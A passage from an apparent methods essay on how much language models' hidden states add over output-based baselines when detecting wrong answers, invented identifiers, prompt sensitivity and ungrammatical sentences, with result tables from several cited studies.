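| Qwen, open recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) | 14% |
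| Llama, open recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) | 14% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) | 16% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) | 24% |
| Llama, multiple choice, fuller text | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 (0.0264 to 0.0515) | 17% |

Every gain is positive, but the hidden states add far less on open recall than on multiple choice, even though they are a much better detector on open recall. The baseline for Qwen's open answers already ranks 98.89% of the wrong–right pairs correctly, so even a perfect detector could add only 0.0111. As a share of the pairs that the baseline gets wrong, the gains on the two tasks are much closer. These shares are rough, since the interval for Qwen's open answers runs from about 5% to 25%, and a perfect score may not be achievable.

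The open recall baseline is so strong because of how the task defines errors. A classifier that sees only the identifiers reaches 0.9826, since the same invented identifiers appear in answers to different prompts and it can learn which ones are invented. Identifiers play much the same role here as word types do in tagging. Li and colleagues tried to split the data so that no identifier appeared in both the training and test sets, but shared prompts and identifiers linked 99.2% of the answers into a single group. We therefore don't know how much the hidden states help with unfamiliar identifiers.

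A related test suggests that the hidden states may help more. Li and colleagues divided the identifiers into five sets and judged each answer only by its identifiers from the set under test. The baseline fell to 0.8094 and the gain rose to 0.0285. The task is somewhat different, because both the labels and the hidden states change.

On open recall, making better use of the hidden states also added little beyond the baseline. Li and colleagues turned each identifier into a separate statement that it exists in the catalogue, ran these statements through Qwen, and trained the detector on the resulting hidden states. The score from hidden states alone improved by 0.0342, from 0.9438 to 0.9780, but the gain over the baseline rose by only 0.0027, to 0.0043. Most of what the better detector had learned was already available from the output.

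### A weak baseline makes a large gain

The last row of the table shows how much the gain depends on the baseline. In the main analysis, the text block for multiple choice contained only the wording of the chosen option. This suits Qwen, which typically replies with a single letter, but Llama's replies have a median length of 886 characters. When Li and colleagues added the full reply, Llama's baseline improved by 0.0224 and the detector with hidden states by only 0.0014, so Llama's gain shrank by about a third. Qwen's gain barely changed, from 0.0289 to 0.0277.

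Removing the generation signals has the opposite effect. Qwen's multiple-choice baseline falls from 0.8198 to 0.5684, and the gain from hidden states rises from 0.0289 to 0.2567. But the score of the detector with hidden states falls from 0.8487 to 0.8251, so a researcher who chose the set-up with the largest gain would get the poorer detector.

Careless fitting can also weaken a baseline, so much that five blocks together do worse than one of them alone. Li and colleagues therefore checked that their baseline was at most 0.02 worse than any single block, a limit set before they looked at the labels. All the baselines in the table passed, but Qwen's multiple-choice baseline scored 0.0059 below the generation signals block alone. Measured from that block, the gain is 0.0231 instead of 0.0289.

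Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, ran into the same difficulty with a much smaller dataset. They wrote physics problems in four versions that differ only in an irrelevant detail. For example, one problem asks for the kinetic energy of an object in a laboratory with a floor area of 10 m², and its other versions change only the area. They called a problem "sensitive" if the probability that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct assigned to the right answer fell by a factor of at least 1.65 between the first version and another. Half of the 140 labeled problems were sensitive. They then used 135 of the problems to try to predict, before the model answered, which ones were sensitive.

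| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Words of the prompt | 0.651 |
| Nine features of the prompt and output | 0.705 |
| Entropy of the next-token probabilities | 0.727 |
| Hidden states | 0.760 |
| Nine features and hidden states | 0.772 |

Adding the hidden states to the nine features raises AUROC by 0.067 (95% interval −0.001 to 0.137). The gain may be real, but 135 problems are too few to tell. It also looks larger than it should, because the nine features together score 0.022 lower than just one of them, entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. That shortfall is slightly more than the 0.02 that Li and colleagues allowed. Compared with entropy alone, the nine features plus the hidden states score 0.045 higher, and the hidden states alone score 0.033 higher (interval −0.074 to 0.141).

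The combination does less well on other measures. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities (lower is better), was 0.229 for the nine features, 0.224 for the nine features with hidden states, and 0.204 for the hidden states alone. The combination probably did worse than the hidden states alone because so many inputs are hard to fit to so few problems. Mishra and colleagues also report that they chose the best-scoring of 28 layers and did not adjust the intervals for that choice. They recommend that researchers compare hidden-state probes with a fitted baseline of this kind, on the same resampled data, because comparisons with the prompt's words alone make the probes look better. Their own probe leads by 0.11 in such a comparison.

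### What probabilities add to hidden states

The reverse comparison is also useful. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, studied whether language models distinguish grammatical sentences from merely likely ones. A common error such as "the key to the cabinets are on the table" can be more probable than a correct but unusual sentence. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the copies. The probe's input was the hidden state at the sentence's last token.

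In six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences on three test sets better than the model's own probability for the sentence did. On pairs of grammatical sentences in which one is implausible, the probability did better. Wang and colleagues then retrained the probe with the sentence's average log-probability per token as an added input, but this did not consistently improve the results across models or test sets.

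If the baseline B is the sentence's probability, this experiment measures the information lost from the baseline. When that loss is close to zero, the baselined and conditional scores are nearly equal, so comparing the probe directly with the probability is a fair way to measure what the hidden states add.

Linear regression on the last token's hidden state explained only 51% to 68% of the variance in the log-probability, depending on the model. The unexplained part evidently did little to help the probe judge grammar.

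There are two reasons for caution about this null result. The log-probability is one number among thousands of inputs, and if its scale is small, a penalty on large weights can suppress its effect. The probe also learned how much weight to give the log-probability from artificially damaged sentences, where probability and grammar may be related differently than in the test sentences.
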